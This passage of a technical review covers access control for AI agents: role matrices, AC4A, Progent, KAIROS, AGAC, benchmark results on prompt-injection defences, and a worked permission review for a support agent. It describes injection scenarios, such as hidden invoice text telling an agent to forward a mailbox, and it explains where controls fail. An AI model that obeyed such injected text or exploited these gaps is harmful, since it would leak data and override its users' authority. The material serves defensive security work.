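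Rate limits work differently, because a quota on calls to a tool lets the first harmful call through and stops, say, the hundredth. OWASP, a community project that publishes lists of common security weaknesses, uses "excessive agency" to mean a system's ability to do damage when its model goes wrong. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists minimal permissions and human approval among the measures that prevent the problem, and logging and rate limits among those that only reduce the damage. Quotas still matter when a thief holds a valid credential, as at Cloudflare. Excessive agency was sixth on the 2025 list, which Malik and colleagues used, and is third on the list that OWASP (2026) released in September.

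The system also compares an agent's results with expected patterns before committing a change. This check runs after the tool has accepted the call, so it too limits damage.

### What agents can change through playbooks

Malik and colleagues publish an access matrix for the whole system. In simplified form, it reads:

| | Telemetry | Corporate and developer systems | Core platform | Devices through a proxy | Devices directly |
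|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human operator** | read, write | read, write | read; write with temporary elevation | read and write with temporary elevation | emergencies only |
| **AI agent** | read, write | read, write | read | read | none |
| **Workflow engine** | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | none |

Elsewhere they describe agents as "read only", which conflicts with the first two cells of the agent's row. An officer should assume that the more permissive version is true until someone shows otherwise. The second cell matters because the files that define everyone's roles are in a Git repository, which is a developer system. If an agent can write there, it might be able to propose a change to its own permissions, and only the human reviewers could block it.

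The agent's row also leaves out what the agent can get a playbook to do. Malik and colleagues list malicious text in an incident description as a way to manipulate an agent. Such text might lead it to request a correctly written restart playbook for a healthy router. The playbook would then be a confused deputy. Its steps are fixed, but the agent may still choose which device it runs on and when. A more useful matrix would give each playbook its own column and record which agents can request it and what inputs they control.

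A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), describes an "Execution Agent" that obtains authorization tokens and applies repairs to the infrastructure. The two papers are compatible if this agent makes all its changes through playbooks, but neither fully explains whether it does. Before each repair, software estimates which services a failed repair would affect and whether enough spare equipment is available, and it blocks repairs above a set level of risk. Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents of well-understood types without human help, and that it made unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases, none of which affected customers. A role couldn't have prevented those repairs, because the system had permission to make them.

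### Eight months of use

The deployment figures are encouraging but come from the system's own developers.

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized writes in eight months | 0 |
| Detected attempts to exceed permissions | 47, all blocked |
| Legitimate operations refused by mistake | 0.3% |
| Average time for a check | 3.2 milliseconds |
| Median time to change a policy | 5.3 days before teams took over, 0.8 days after |
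| Policy conflicts per month | 8.2 before, 1.4 after |

"Unauthorized" presumably means not permitted by the roles as written, so a harmful write that a careless role allowed would not count. The 47 attempts are only those the system detected, and Malik and colleagues do not report testing it against deliberate attacks.

The number of daily operations is also unclear. The paper's summary gives "thousands of operations daily", but its results table gives 450 a day across all agents. The larger figure may include playbooks. At 450 a day, an error rate of 0.3% means an operation is wrongly refused once or twice a day, which engineers could probably tolerate.

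The faster policy changes are plausible, because a tool's own team no longer has to wait for a central team. The drop in conflicts is harder to attribute to the handover, because teams took over in the fourth month, when everybody had more experience with the system, and there was no comparison group.

### Checking the person before the agent runs

A simpler design makes the main access check before a request reaches the agent. *Securing AI Agents* (Ganie, 2025) describes such a framework for MYWAI, an industrial platform whose agents retrieve manuals and predict machine failures. The user logs in with a password and a second factor and receives a signed token with one of three roles: Admin, User or Client. When the user requests an action on a resource, the software checks the role's permissions before passing the request to the agent.

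This stops a Client from reconfiguring an agent. But the published procedure has no separate check on the agent's later tool calls. If an agent has access to every machine's records, an authorized question could still lead it to the wrong ones.

Ganie tested a prototype with 50 unauthorized requests. Roles alone blocked 44, and roles with a second factor blocked 49. These results are odd because a fixed table of permissions should block all 50 if its entries are right, and Ganie doesn't explain the misses. In a separate test of 30 prompt injection attacks, 22 succeeded without access control, 6 with roles, and 1 with roles and a second factor. The drop from 6 to 1 is even odder, because a second factor helps to establish who is typing but doesn't make a model less likely to follow a bad instruction. Perhaps some of the simulated attackers failed to log in. The attacks were also typed questions,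 so we can learn little from them about instructions hidden in a manual.

### Separating tools from records

The network system includes data centres in the role, whereas Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, separate the role from the data it can reach. Their system manages work orders for businesses with many shops and has 85 tools. An access matrix of roles and tools, M ∈ {0,1}^(|R|×|T|), has a 1 wherever a role may use a tool. A second rule limits which records the tool returns, by customer organisation, brand, store and user. For example, a store manager's role allows searching for tickets, but the manager of Store A gets only Store A's tickets.

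The second rule limits whose data a read-only tool returns, which the proposed router table for OpenClaw did not do. It also means fewer roles are needed, since the managers of 300 stores can share one.

Pan and Hou leave every tool visible to the model and block calls to the forbidden ones. The agent can then explain that a tool exists but the user's role doesn't permit it. This helps honest users more than hiding the tool would, but it also reveals possible targets to anyone looking for tools to misuse.

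After the role and record checks, the software calculates a risk level from 0 (low) to 3 (critical) and asks for human approval at 2 or above. Creating a ticket starts at 0. Creating 50 adds one level for affecting more than ten items and another for being a batch. If all the tickets belong to the manager's own store, the software subtracts one level, leaving 1, so an agent can create all 50 without approval. Whether that is sensible depends on what happens once a ticket is created.

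Pan and Hou report that agents made 1,247 calls that changed something over four weeks, and that 23 of them (1.84%) triggered an unnecessary increase in risk level. They also report that risk levels rose for 18.3% of such calls on average. If that rate applies to the same period, there were about 228 increases, and roughly one in ten was unnecessary. They report no attacks on the permission checks.

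### What team-defined roles cost

The case for letting teams write roles is that they know what their tools do. The topology team, for example, knows whether a query can return passwords, which a central security office probably doesn't. The role files are also readable, and every change has an author and a reviewer.

But the number of roles can grow quickly. *Role-Based Access Control in Retrospect* (Franqueira and Wieringa, 2012) gives the example of bank tellers whose permissions depend on their branch, so that "teller" becomes "teller-A" and "teller-B". Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) warn in *Adding Attributes to Role Based Access Control* that a large organisation may need thousands of roles. NetOps-DRI can multiply in the same way because its data centres are part of the role. If 15 jobs each need a separate role for each of 20 regions, the organisation needs 300 roles. With separate limits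 on records, as in Pan and Hou's design, it would need 15 roles and 20 regional limits.

Adding more roles doesn't necessarily make each one narrower. Microsoft advises building roles around small tasks, such as drafting a ticket, "not teams or org charts". The NetOps-DRI role covers a whole job, so an agent that only needs to check one interface can also view devices and workflows. The research systems AC4A and Progent are based on the view that roles are too coarse for agents.

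Inheritance shortens a role's definition but makes the role harder to review. The NetOps-DRI file lists only one operation, reading an interface's status. The role also inherits at least two operations from Topology-Reader and whatever the viewer roles for the other two tools allow, all defined in other teams' files. If the topology team adds an operation to Topology-Reader, every role built on it gains that operation, possibly in under 30 seconds and without the network operations team editing anything. Whenever any of these files changes, an officer should ask for the expanded list of operations and compare it with the last approved one.

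It is clear who owns a tool, but much less clear who owns a role that combines three tools. The network operations team appears as the author of NetOps-DRI, but the operation it added belongs to the topology team and wasn't in Topology-Reader. Malik and colleagues don't specify whether the topology team has to approve such an addition. If it doesn't, a team can give itself operations that the tool's owners left out on purpose. Central rules that no team can override provide some protection, but Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the design relies on tool teams having enough security expertise to write correct policies. Even a competent team may not realise what its viewer role allows when another team combines it with two others. Microsoft therefore recommends analysing an agent's combined permissions. This analysis needs a named owner who can refuse a combination even when each tool's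 team has approved its own part.

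## AC4A and Progent: permissions set for each task

The main objection to roles for agents is that a role such as NetOps-DRI covers a whole job, while a task needs only a few operations on particular records. Narrower roles only partly solve this when the agent chooses its operations as it works. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that a fixed set of permissions large enough for every task an agent supports will often exceed what any one task requires.

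According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for role-based permissions because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the permissions when someone assigns the task.

Defenders of roles can reply that an officer can review 15 roles but not 10,000 policies that software wrote a moment before use. This seems right, but a system can use both, with a role setting an upper limit that people have reviewed and a task policy allowing less. The *Empirical Evaluation* design combines the two with company policy. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) keeps roles as the unit but has the agent load them as a task requires. An agent that has loaded only the first-line support role can't make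 an administrator's call. But it can load a second role if the conversation changes subject, so an officer should review the whole list of roles it may load.

### AC4A: permissions on data

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to data instead of tools. Each application describes its data as a tree. A calendar's tree might run from years to months to days, and a permission for a year covers all its months. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with "read". A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means every January. Each application defines its own actions, usually "read", "write" and "create". Separating "create" from "write" lets an agent add an event without being able to change or delete the others.

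When the agent calls a tool, AC4A intercepts the call and checks it:

1. The application's "permission function" turns the call and its input values into a list of needed permissions.
2. For each action, AC4A subtracts what the user has granted from what the call needs.
3. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A blocks it and shows the user what is missing.

For example, a request for events from 1 January to 15 February might need read permission for both months. If the user has granted permission only for January, the request still lacks permission for February, so AC4A blocks the call.

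The application also supplies the code that does the subtraction, and a mistake there could let through calls the user never authorized. Sharma and Grossman write that the check is safe as long as this code never returns anything outside the original need, but the code must also keep every part of the need that no permission covers. Code that always returned nothing would meet their condition, and once the user had granted any read permission, even for a single day, the agent could read the whole calendar.

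For agents that click on pages in a browser instead of calling the application's programming interface, a configuration file links parts of each page to the same resources and actions. On Outlook's calendar page, for instance, the week view needs read permission for the month shown, and the "New event" button needs create permission. AC4A covers whatever the agent lacks permission for before the agent sees the page. A permission for June therefore applies to both the website and the programming interface.

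Any part of a page that the file doesn't mention stays visible. If Microsoft redesigned the calendar and the file no longer matched it, AC4A could expose the events. Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining these files and the permission functions to be AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

Users grant permissions on a dashboard, though a company could give that job to supervisors or its legal department. A language model can turn a sentence such as "let the agent see my calendar for July" into a permission for the user to review. When AC4A refuses a request, the agent can ask the user, look for another way to do the task, or have a model suggest the missing permission for approval. In AC4A's YOLO mode, the model grants the missing permission itself. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log.

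Permissions in AC4A last until someone removes them. If a user lets the agent edit one event on a certain date, the agent may later delete another event on that date. AC4A therefore limits an agent to its current task only if someone removes the old permissions.

### Progent: rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) expresses permissions as rules about tools and the values an agent may enter. A rule might read `allow send_email when to == "maria@example.com"`. Conditions can also check whether a value is in a list, match a text pattern or compare numbers. For example, a rule can allow payments only up to $200, which AC4A cannot yet express neatly. "Forbid" rules take priority over "allow" rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then receives an explanation and continues with the task.

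A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. The policy can then change after each tool call:

1. A model sees the request and the call, but not the result, and decides whether the result might justify a change.
2. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy, P′, to replace the current one, P.
3. An SMT solver, a program that settles questions about logical formulas, checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows.
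4. If the new policy allows nothing extra, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval.

The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that always accepts or always refuses. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The protection this gives depends on the starting policy. If the model's first policy lets the agent email anyone, later policies can allow that too.

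Progent also has "generic policies", which people write and which apply to every task. An officer could use one to set an upper limit on a role's permissions, but would have to write that limit as "forbid" rules. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policies never allow more than the generic policy does. Their published procedure doesn't guarantee this, because when no generic rule matches a call, it checks the task policy, which can allow the call. The task policy also can't narrow a generic "allow" rule.

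### The same task in both systems

Suppose the accounts clerk asks an agent to add up June's invoices and email the total to the clerk's manager, Maria. The agent has to look up Maria's address in the staff directory. One of the invoice emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox to an outsider.

| Stage | AC4A | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the agent starts** | The clerk grants read permission for June's invoices and the staff directory. | A model writes rules that allow a search of June's invoices and a directory look-up. |
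| **The agent finds Maria's address** | Nothing changes. | A model proposes a rule that allows email to Maria. The solver finds an expansion, and the clerk approves it. |
| **The agent emails the total** | AC4A blocks the call and shows the missing permission. The clerk grants it, and the agent tries again. | The call matches the new rule and goes ahead. |
| **The agent tries to email the outsider** | AC4A blocks the call, because no permission covers that recipient. | Progent blocks the call, unless a model has proposed a rule for it and the clerk has approved. |
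| **After the task** | The permissions remain until the clerk removes them. | The next task starts with a new policy. |

The clerk does more of the work of setting permissions with AC4A, while Progent leaves most of it to a model. Both protect the mailbox only if the clerk refuses to add the outsider. If the agent used a webmail page instead, the AC4A permissions would still apply, but Progent cannot control clicks on a screen.

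Neither system would stop the agent from sending Maria a false total if text in an invoice misled it, because that call uses only permissions the task requires. Shi and colleagues state that such attacks are outside Progent's scope.

### How well they work

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game of noughts and crosses and on a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini. When the agent had permission to read the calendar for June, it could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could not book a flight until the user granted permission for that flight, and it then needed separate permission to read the credit card. The same limits applied to the browser agent. The checks worked in these cases, but Sharma and Grossman report no baseline, attack success rate, task completion rate or delay.

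Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt injection benchmarks, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, which has ten scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues give no figures for added time or cost, but the design requires at least one extra model call after every tool call.

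Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% attack success rate in a setting that automatically approved every expansion, to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing in that test, and the low rate was due to the policies the model wrote. Attack success was 2.5% when Progent kept the first policy unchanged throughout the task, and zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

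Later tests by other teams were less favourable to Progent. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reran AgentDojo with newer models and collected Progent's results on two harder benchmarks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a model rewrites each attack over several rounds to get past the defence. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sets 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent must change its plan as it learns more. Each pair of figures below shows the result for an agent with no defence, then for the same agent with Progent.

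| Benchmark and agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 11.5% | 82.7% → 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% → 5.4% | 87.0% → 82.1% |
| AgentDojo, Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% → 8.0% | 29.8% → 31.8% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 7.7% | 66.7% → 63.2% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |

Hempel and colleagues developed a competing system and ran each of their own configurations only once, so small differences mean little. But the last row shows a serious problem for Progent, which blocked nearly all the attacks but also nearly all the legitimate work. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, whereas all of AgentDyn's do. AgentDyn also gives the agent about 33 tools per task on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in completed work to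 the difficulty of writing accurate policies for so many tools.

The same difference casts doubt on another encouraging result, Shi and colleagues' finding that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. An agent that keeps discovering new steps would probably need approval much more often.

A small independent rerun in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) also found that Progent sharply reduced attacks. An attack aimed at Progent's policy-writing model did no better. *guardscope* (2026) counts this as the only published adaptive test of such a system, which overlooks the AutoDojo result. Two tests on weak models are still little evidence about a determined attacker.

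The newest models need less protection against AgentDojo's standard attack. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash resisted it in all 20 banking cases without any defence, though Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks under attack. The only effect of a strict list of allowed payments was to cut task completion from 100% to 80% when there was no attack, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. An officer should therefore treat the GPT-4o results as historical. But rewritten attacks succeeded against the recent model DeepSeek-v4-Pro in 8.2% of AutoDojo's cases.

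### Rules based on attributes

Attribute-based access control decides each request from facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to agents in *AgentGuard*. Before each tool call, their software sends details of the call to a central server, which allows the call, denies it or sends it for review. A rule can refer to the agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool's input values, the destination address, and what the agent has already done in the session.

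In the invoice example, a rule could forbid email to outside addresses once the agent has opened the invoice mailbox. A role can't do this, because it stays the same after the agent opens the mailbox. The rule also applies to every task, so nobody has to predict what this clerk will ask for. That makes attribute rules easier to audit than policies a model writes for each task, but less exact. The agent could still email any colleague, whereas Progent would limit it to Maria.

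AgentGuard can also have a language model or a person check a call. Luo and colleagues compare its features with those of ten other systems, including Progent, but report no tests of how many attacks it stops or how much ordinary work it blocks.

### A model as judge

Task-based access control grants the permissions for a task when it starts and withdraws them when it ends. The idea dates from the 1990s, when administrators listed the permissions for each known task in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) replaces the list with a language model for new tasks. The agent submits a goal, and the model writes a policy, a set of pairs such as "customer database, read". The model also gives the task a risk score and estimates its own uncertainty. If either is too high, a security officer has to approve the policy; otherwise,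 the agent gets a short-lived token.

Fleming and colleagues give two hypothetical examples, using a risk limit of 8 out of 10 and an uncertainty limit of 0.6. An agent that wants to isolate a compromised database and restore a backup scores 9.5 for risk and 0.75 for uncertainty, so the request goes to a person. An agent that wants to count new sales leads and post the number to Slack scores 3.0 for risk and 0.10 for uncertainty, so it gets its token automatically.

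They ran no experiments. The policy covers only tools and types of operation, so permission to count today's leads could let the agent read every customer in the database. Progent's conditions and AC4A's trees are more precise. The risk score depends on the most sensitive tool in the plan, so a task that reads a million harmless-looking records scores no higher than one that reads a single record.

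Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent could word its goal to get a broader policy, and that nobody has yet shown that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. A goal worded to get a broad policy might also cause the model to output low risk and high confidence, and then no person would see the request.

### Can a model set the limits?

A model that writes permissions can get them wrong because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a task description may be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. Vague requests give the model the least information for writing a policy, and they can also make attacks more likely to succeed. On AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded in 13.9% of cases when the user had fully specified the task and in 66.7% when the user had left the actions open.

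One defense is to keep hostile text away from the model, as Progent does when it writes the first policy. This helps most when the request contains everything the model needs. It doesn't help later, when a model has to read tool results to update the policy, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a hostile result might lead the model to loosen the limits. Fleming and colleagues' design also lacks this defense, because the agent describes its own goal, possibly after reading an attacker's email.

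Progent lets the model propose updates to permissions and uses ordinary code to detect any expansion. The code can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate, so the approver must decide. If the approver is the clerk, an attack that fools the model produces an approval request in the middle of a real task, much like the consent page that a hidden instruction can trigger in MCP.

KAIROS instead has a second model judge only the doubtful cases. Ordinary code blocks any action that a written rule forbids. It allows an action if the recipient, address or command comes from a trusted source and no sensitive data would go to an unapproved destination. It holds everything else for the second model, which cannot override a written rule. Where possible, the agent continues in the meantime on a temporary copy of its files.

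On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, KAIROS cut attack success to 2.7% and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. When Hempel and colleagues blocked every doubtful action instead of asking the model, attack success barely changed but completion fell to 42.7%. The model's judgement made the agent far more useful with little loss of security. It added 17.7% to the tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) the agent used in ordinary runs. AgentDojo is a fairly easy test, though, and KAIROS let through 8.8% of AutoDojo's rewritten attacks. Those attacks worked on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's.

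No one has found a way to remove the model's judgement from setting permissions without making the agent much less useful. A sensible compromise is to have people set the maximum permissions, let a model narrow them for each task, and send requests to expand them to someone who has time to read them. Even a careful approver will have trouble judging a request for a tool whose name doesn't make clear what it does.

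### AGAC: permission for effects

AGAC, Wei and Xiong's proposed model for authorizing effects, is meant to solve that problem. Before the agent plans, someone issues a "grant", a list of permitted effects. Each effect has an action and a resource, and may have a recipient and an amount. Each tool call comes with an "effect contract", a signed list of every effect the call could cause. If C is the set of effects in the grant and κ(c) is the contract for call c, the enforcement point allows the call only if κ(c) ⊆ C.

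The grant for the clerk's task would contain two main effects: reading June's invoices and disclosing the total to Maria. Suppose the agent also has a tool called `summarise_documents`, which sends its input to another company. Someone approving tools by name might well allow it. Under AGAC, the tool's contract would list the disclosure to that company, and the enforcement point would refuse the call because the grant doesn't include that disclosure.

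In this model, an organisation can still derive the effects in a grant from a person's role. It can also use attributes to determine those effects or set conditions on them.

Wei and Xiong prove five results, each under stated assumptions.

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| An agent cannot pass on more authority than it has. | Enforcement points verify every signed grant and check every effect. |
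| Text that the agent reads cannot add effects to the grant. | Grants and contracts arrive signed, separately from ordinary text, and enforcement points check every effect. |
| Every effect that occurs is in the grant. | Contracts leave nothing out, and every effect passes an enforcement point. |
| Agents that share a budget cannot overspend it. | A shared ledger reserves money before each payment and blocks payments when it is unavailable. |
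| Restrictions survive as a request moves between systems. | Each system passes on the restrictions and the labels on data with their meaning intact. |

The proofs are short because their assumptions are strong. If every contract is complete and an enforcement point compares every effect with the grant, it follows almost immediately that nothing outside the grant can happen. Getting a complete contract for another company's service is the hard part. Wei and Xiong want the service's operator, or an auditor it authorizes, to sign a contract for each version, and they block any call whose contract is unknown. AC4A similarly depends on someone correctly describing what each call touches in its permission functions. The last result does not yet apply to tools connected through MCP, which has no standard field for these labels.

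The results are also narrower than they may seem. Hostile text can't add a recipient, but if the grant names two possible recipients, the text can influence which one gets the total. The budget result covers only a single task. Someone who splits a purchase into ten tasks with a $50 budget each can spend $500, so Wei and Xiong add an overall limit for each person.

Wei and Xiong also require fresh human approval for grants that include irreversible effects, and they count disclosures as irreversible. The clerk would therefore need approval for any task that ends in an email, even if the email contains only a single number. With so many requests, people could tire and start approving them automatically, which Wei and Xiong themselves call a security vulnerability.

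AGAC has no attack success rate, task completion rate or measured delay to compare with Progent's. Wei and Xiong propose six measures for future tests, including the share of granted effects that a task uses, the number of approvals per task, and how long effects continue after someone revokes a grant. They have not validated these measures at scale. They also do not know how much overhead would come from keeping the contracts accurate and running the shared ledger, and they acknowledge that high overhead could keep AGAC out of ordinary use.

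## A worked security review: the access matrix of a customer support agent

Even when software sets an agent's permissions for each task, a person has to review the upper limit on those permissions. Many other agents have only the permissions somebody gave them before deployment. In both cases, a security officer receives a list of requested permissions and decides which to grant. An access matrix is a simple way to do this, and a small example shows its uses and gaps.

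### Lampson's matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) proposed the matrix as a single model for the many unrelated protection mechanisms of the time, such as passwords, file directories and limits on memory. Each row is a "domain", a context in which a program has certain powers, and each column is an object, such as a file or another program. Element A[i, j] is the set of actions that domain i may perform on object j, for example {read, write}.

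Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so computers rarely store the whole table. Lampson described two ways to store only the filled cells. An access control list, such as the ACL on a ServiceNow agent, is a column kept with its object, listing everyone who may use that object and how. A capability list is a row kept with its domain, listing everything the domain may use. An officer should read the matrix both ways, because the column for exporting customer records shows who could copy the whole database, and the agent's row shows what an attacker gains by taking over the agent.

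Roles make the matrix small enough to read. If a company has 200 clerks, 10 supervisors and 3 auditors, a matrix of people and six operations has 1,278 cells. A matrix of roles has 18, and a separate list records who holds which role. Together these determine the full matrix, but a reviewer can still miss permissions that come from combining roles. Someone who is both a supervisor and an auditor gets the permissions of both, and no single row of the role matrix shows that combination.

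### The rule for effective authority

What a user can do through an agent depends on the user's row, the agent's row and the task. The usual rule is an intersection, like the one in Malik and colleagues' network system:

E = P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task),

where P(task) is the set of permissions the user delegates for the task. The agent may perform an operation only if all three sets contain it.

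Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) demonstrates the first two sets with documents that belong to departments. Bob may read Finance and Admin documents, and his agent may read Finance and Engineering documents. Bob can therefore read only Finance and public documents through the agent, which reduces his access from three of the five documents to two. A different agent with access to every department still can't show him an HR file.

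A preview feature in Business Central, Microsoft's business management software, applies the same rule. If the agent stops to ask for help, the task continues with the permissions of whoever answers, who may not be the person who started it.

The third set is harder to obtain. ATH Protocol, a scheme for issuing tokens to agents, uses the permissions the agent requests for the task. This narrows the authority of a well-behaved agent, but an agent misled by prompt injection might request every permission, in which case the third set would not narrow its authority at all.

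The rule also assumes there is a user. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user from those started by a schedule, an alarm or another agent's request. Red Hat's demonstration refuses every request that has no user. A company that wants the agent to run a nightly job has to review the agent's row without relying on a user's permissions to narrow it.

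For some agents the intersection is too strict. A customer who asks a chat agent for a refund has no permission to make refunds, so an agent limited to the intersection would always refuse. The company would have to write a row for customers that applies only when they act through the agent. That row might allow a small refund on their own orders.

### An agent that requests six permissions

In this invented example, a company wants an agent to help its support staff, and the developer requests six operations. The table shows what each role may do without the agent.

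| | Read ticket | Read customer record | Refund up to €50 | Refund above €50 | Send external email | Export all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clerk** | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| **Supervisor** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **Auditor** | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The staff's own rights fill 12 of the 18 cells. In the developer's first design, the agent uses a shared service account with all six permissions and doesn't check who is asking. This fills all 18 cells, including six that should be empty. Clerks gain large refunds and export, supervisors gain export, and auditors gain email and refunds of any size.

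The officer first removes large refunds and export from the service account. Every role can now use the remaining four operations through the agent, so 12 cells are open. The staff's own permissions also fill 12 cells, but not the same ones, because auditors shouldn't be able to make small refunds or send email. The officer then adds a check on the user, so the agent does only what both its own row and the user's row allow. This closes the two auditor cells and leaves 10 open, all of them proper.

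| Design | Open cells | Improper | Staff rights missing from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account, six operations | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Shared account, four operations | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Six operations and a user check | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Four operations and a user check | 10 | 0 | 2 |

By these counts, the third design looks best because it matches the staff's rights exactly. But user checks can fail, and the fourth design limits the damage when they do. An impostor who passed as a supervisor, as Costello passed as an administrator in BodySnatcher, could make a large refund under the third design but not under the fourth. The same is true of a hidden instruction in a ticket that a real supervisor asks the agent to handle. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however good its reasoning.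 That holds as long as the agent can't find another credential.

The two missing rights are only a small inconvenience to the staff, because supervisors can still make large refunds in the payment system and auditors can still export records from the database.

The task can narrow the agent's authority further. If a clerk asks only for a summary of a ticket, the delegated set might contain just the two reading operations, which reduces the agent's effective authority when acting for the clerk from four operations to two. The agent's authority can also grow during a task. If an auditor starts a task and a clerk then answers the agent's question, the agent could make small refunds and send email under Business Central's rule.

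### Five questions for each permission

For each operation, the officer asks what it is for, who owns the data or money, which credential the agent will use, what limits apply, and when a person must approve it. The answers for the support agent might look like this, with the credential left out because it is the same for every operation.

| Operation | Purpose given | Owner | Limit | Approval | Decision |
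|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read ticket** | learn what the customer wants | support | none | none | grant |
| **Read customer record** | check the order | customer data team | one per call | none | grant |
| **Refund up to €50** | settle small complaints | finance | one per order | none | grant |
| **Refund above €50** | supervisors sometimes need it | finance | none | supervisor | refuse |
| **Send external email** | reply to the customer | support | no attachments | none | grant |
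| **Export all records** | may be useful later | customer data team | none | none | refuse |

The officer refuses any permission that lacks a good reason, and "may be useful later" isn't a good reason. The reason for large refunds is better, but it only justifies giving the permission to supervisors, who already have it. An organisation can also refuse some permissions to all agents in advance. For example, Microsoft blocks agent identities from a set of high-risk permissions in Microsoft Graph, its programming interface for company data.

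The credential should be a short-lived token that identifies both the agent and the clerk. If the agent used the clerk's login, nobody could tell from the log which of them had issued a refund. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends separate agent identities for this reason.

An agent's limits need more thought than a clerk's because the agent works much faster. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a proof by Parakhin that the number of unauthorized operations after a revocation can grow with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. Suppose the support agent can make two refunds a second, and the payment service accepts a token for its full five minutes. The agent could still make up to 600 refunds, worth up to €30,000, after someone revokes its access. A cap of 20 refunds per token would limit the loss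 to €1,000, however fast the agent works.

Surapani and colleagues recommend that the organisation keep a record of each agent's owner, purpose and permitted tools. The record also includes details that one for an ordinary service account would lack, such as the model, the agent's memory, the sources it reads from and whether it may create other agents. These details matter when somebody later changes one of them.

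### Permissions granted and permissions used

A few months after launch, the officer can compare the permissions granted with the use recorded in the log. If G is the set of open cells and U is the set of cells used, the officer should question the cells in G \ U. Suppose no auditor has opened the support agent and no supervisor has made a refund through it. Then U has 7 of the 10 cells. The officer might close the agent to auditors. Removing the supervisors' small refunds would achieve little, because the agent still needs that operation for clerks. If the largest refund so far was €30, lowering the refund limit would achieve more.

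The log is only a starting point, though. Auditors may do most of their work once a year, so they may still need a permission that the log shows as unused. The agent might also use permissions it doesn't need, for example by opening the customer's record for every ticket, even when the customer only asks about opening hours.

Replaying tasks can settle some of these doubts. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called SkillScope that replays tasks to judge whether an action exceeds the permissions the task needs. An officer could do something similar by running a week of old tickets through a test copy of the support system with one permission removed, then counting how many the agent still handles correctly. The agent may work without a permission it used every day, because it can choose another plan.

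Zhou and Zhang also want evaluations to cover the unauthorized effects that remain possible, as well as the agent's observed behaviour. In the developer's first design, the log might show no refunds by auditors for a year, even though an auditor could make one with a single request.

### Reading a record, then sending an email

Every open cell now has a purpose and belongs to someone entitled to use it, but the agent can still leak customer data. Hidden instructions in a ticket could lead it to read the customer's record and email the contents to an outsider. The matrix allows both the clerk and the agent to read the record and to send email, but no cell covers reading a record and then emailing its contents. As Zhou and Zhang put it, permission to access a document need not include permission to transmit it.

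An officer could check every pair of operations, which is easy for four operations (six pairs) but tedious for 30 (435 pairs). Tallam cites Bhattarai and Vu for a quicker test, checking whether an agent combines untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to act on the outside world. The support agent has all three because it reads tickets, accesses customer records and sends email.

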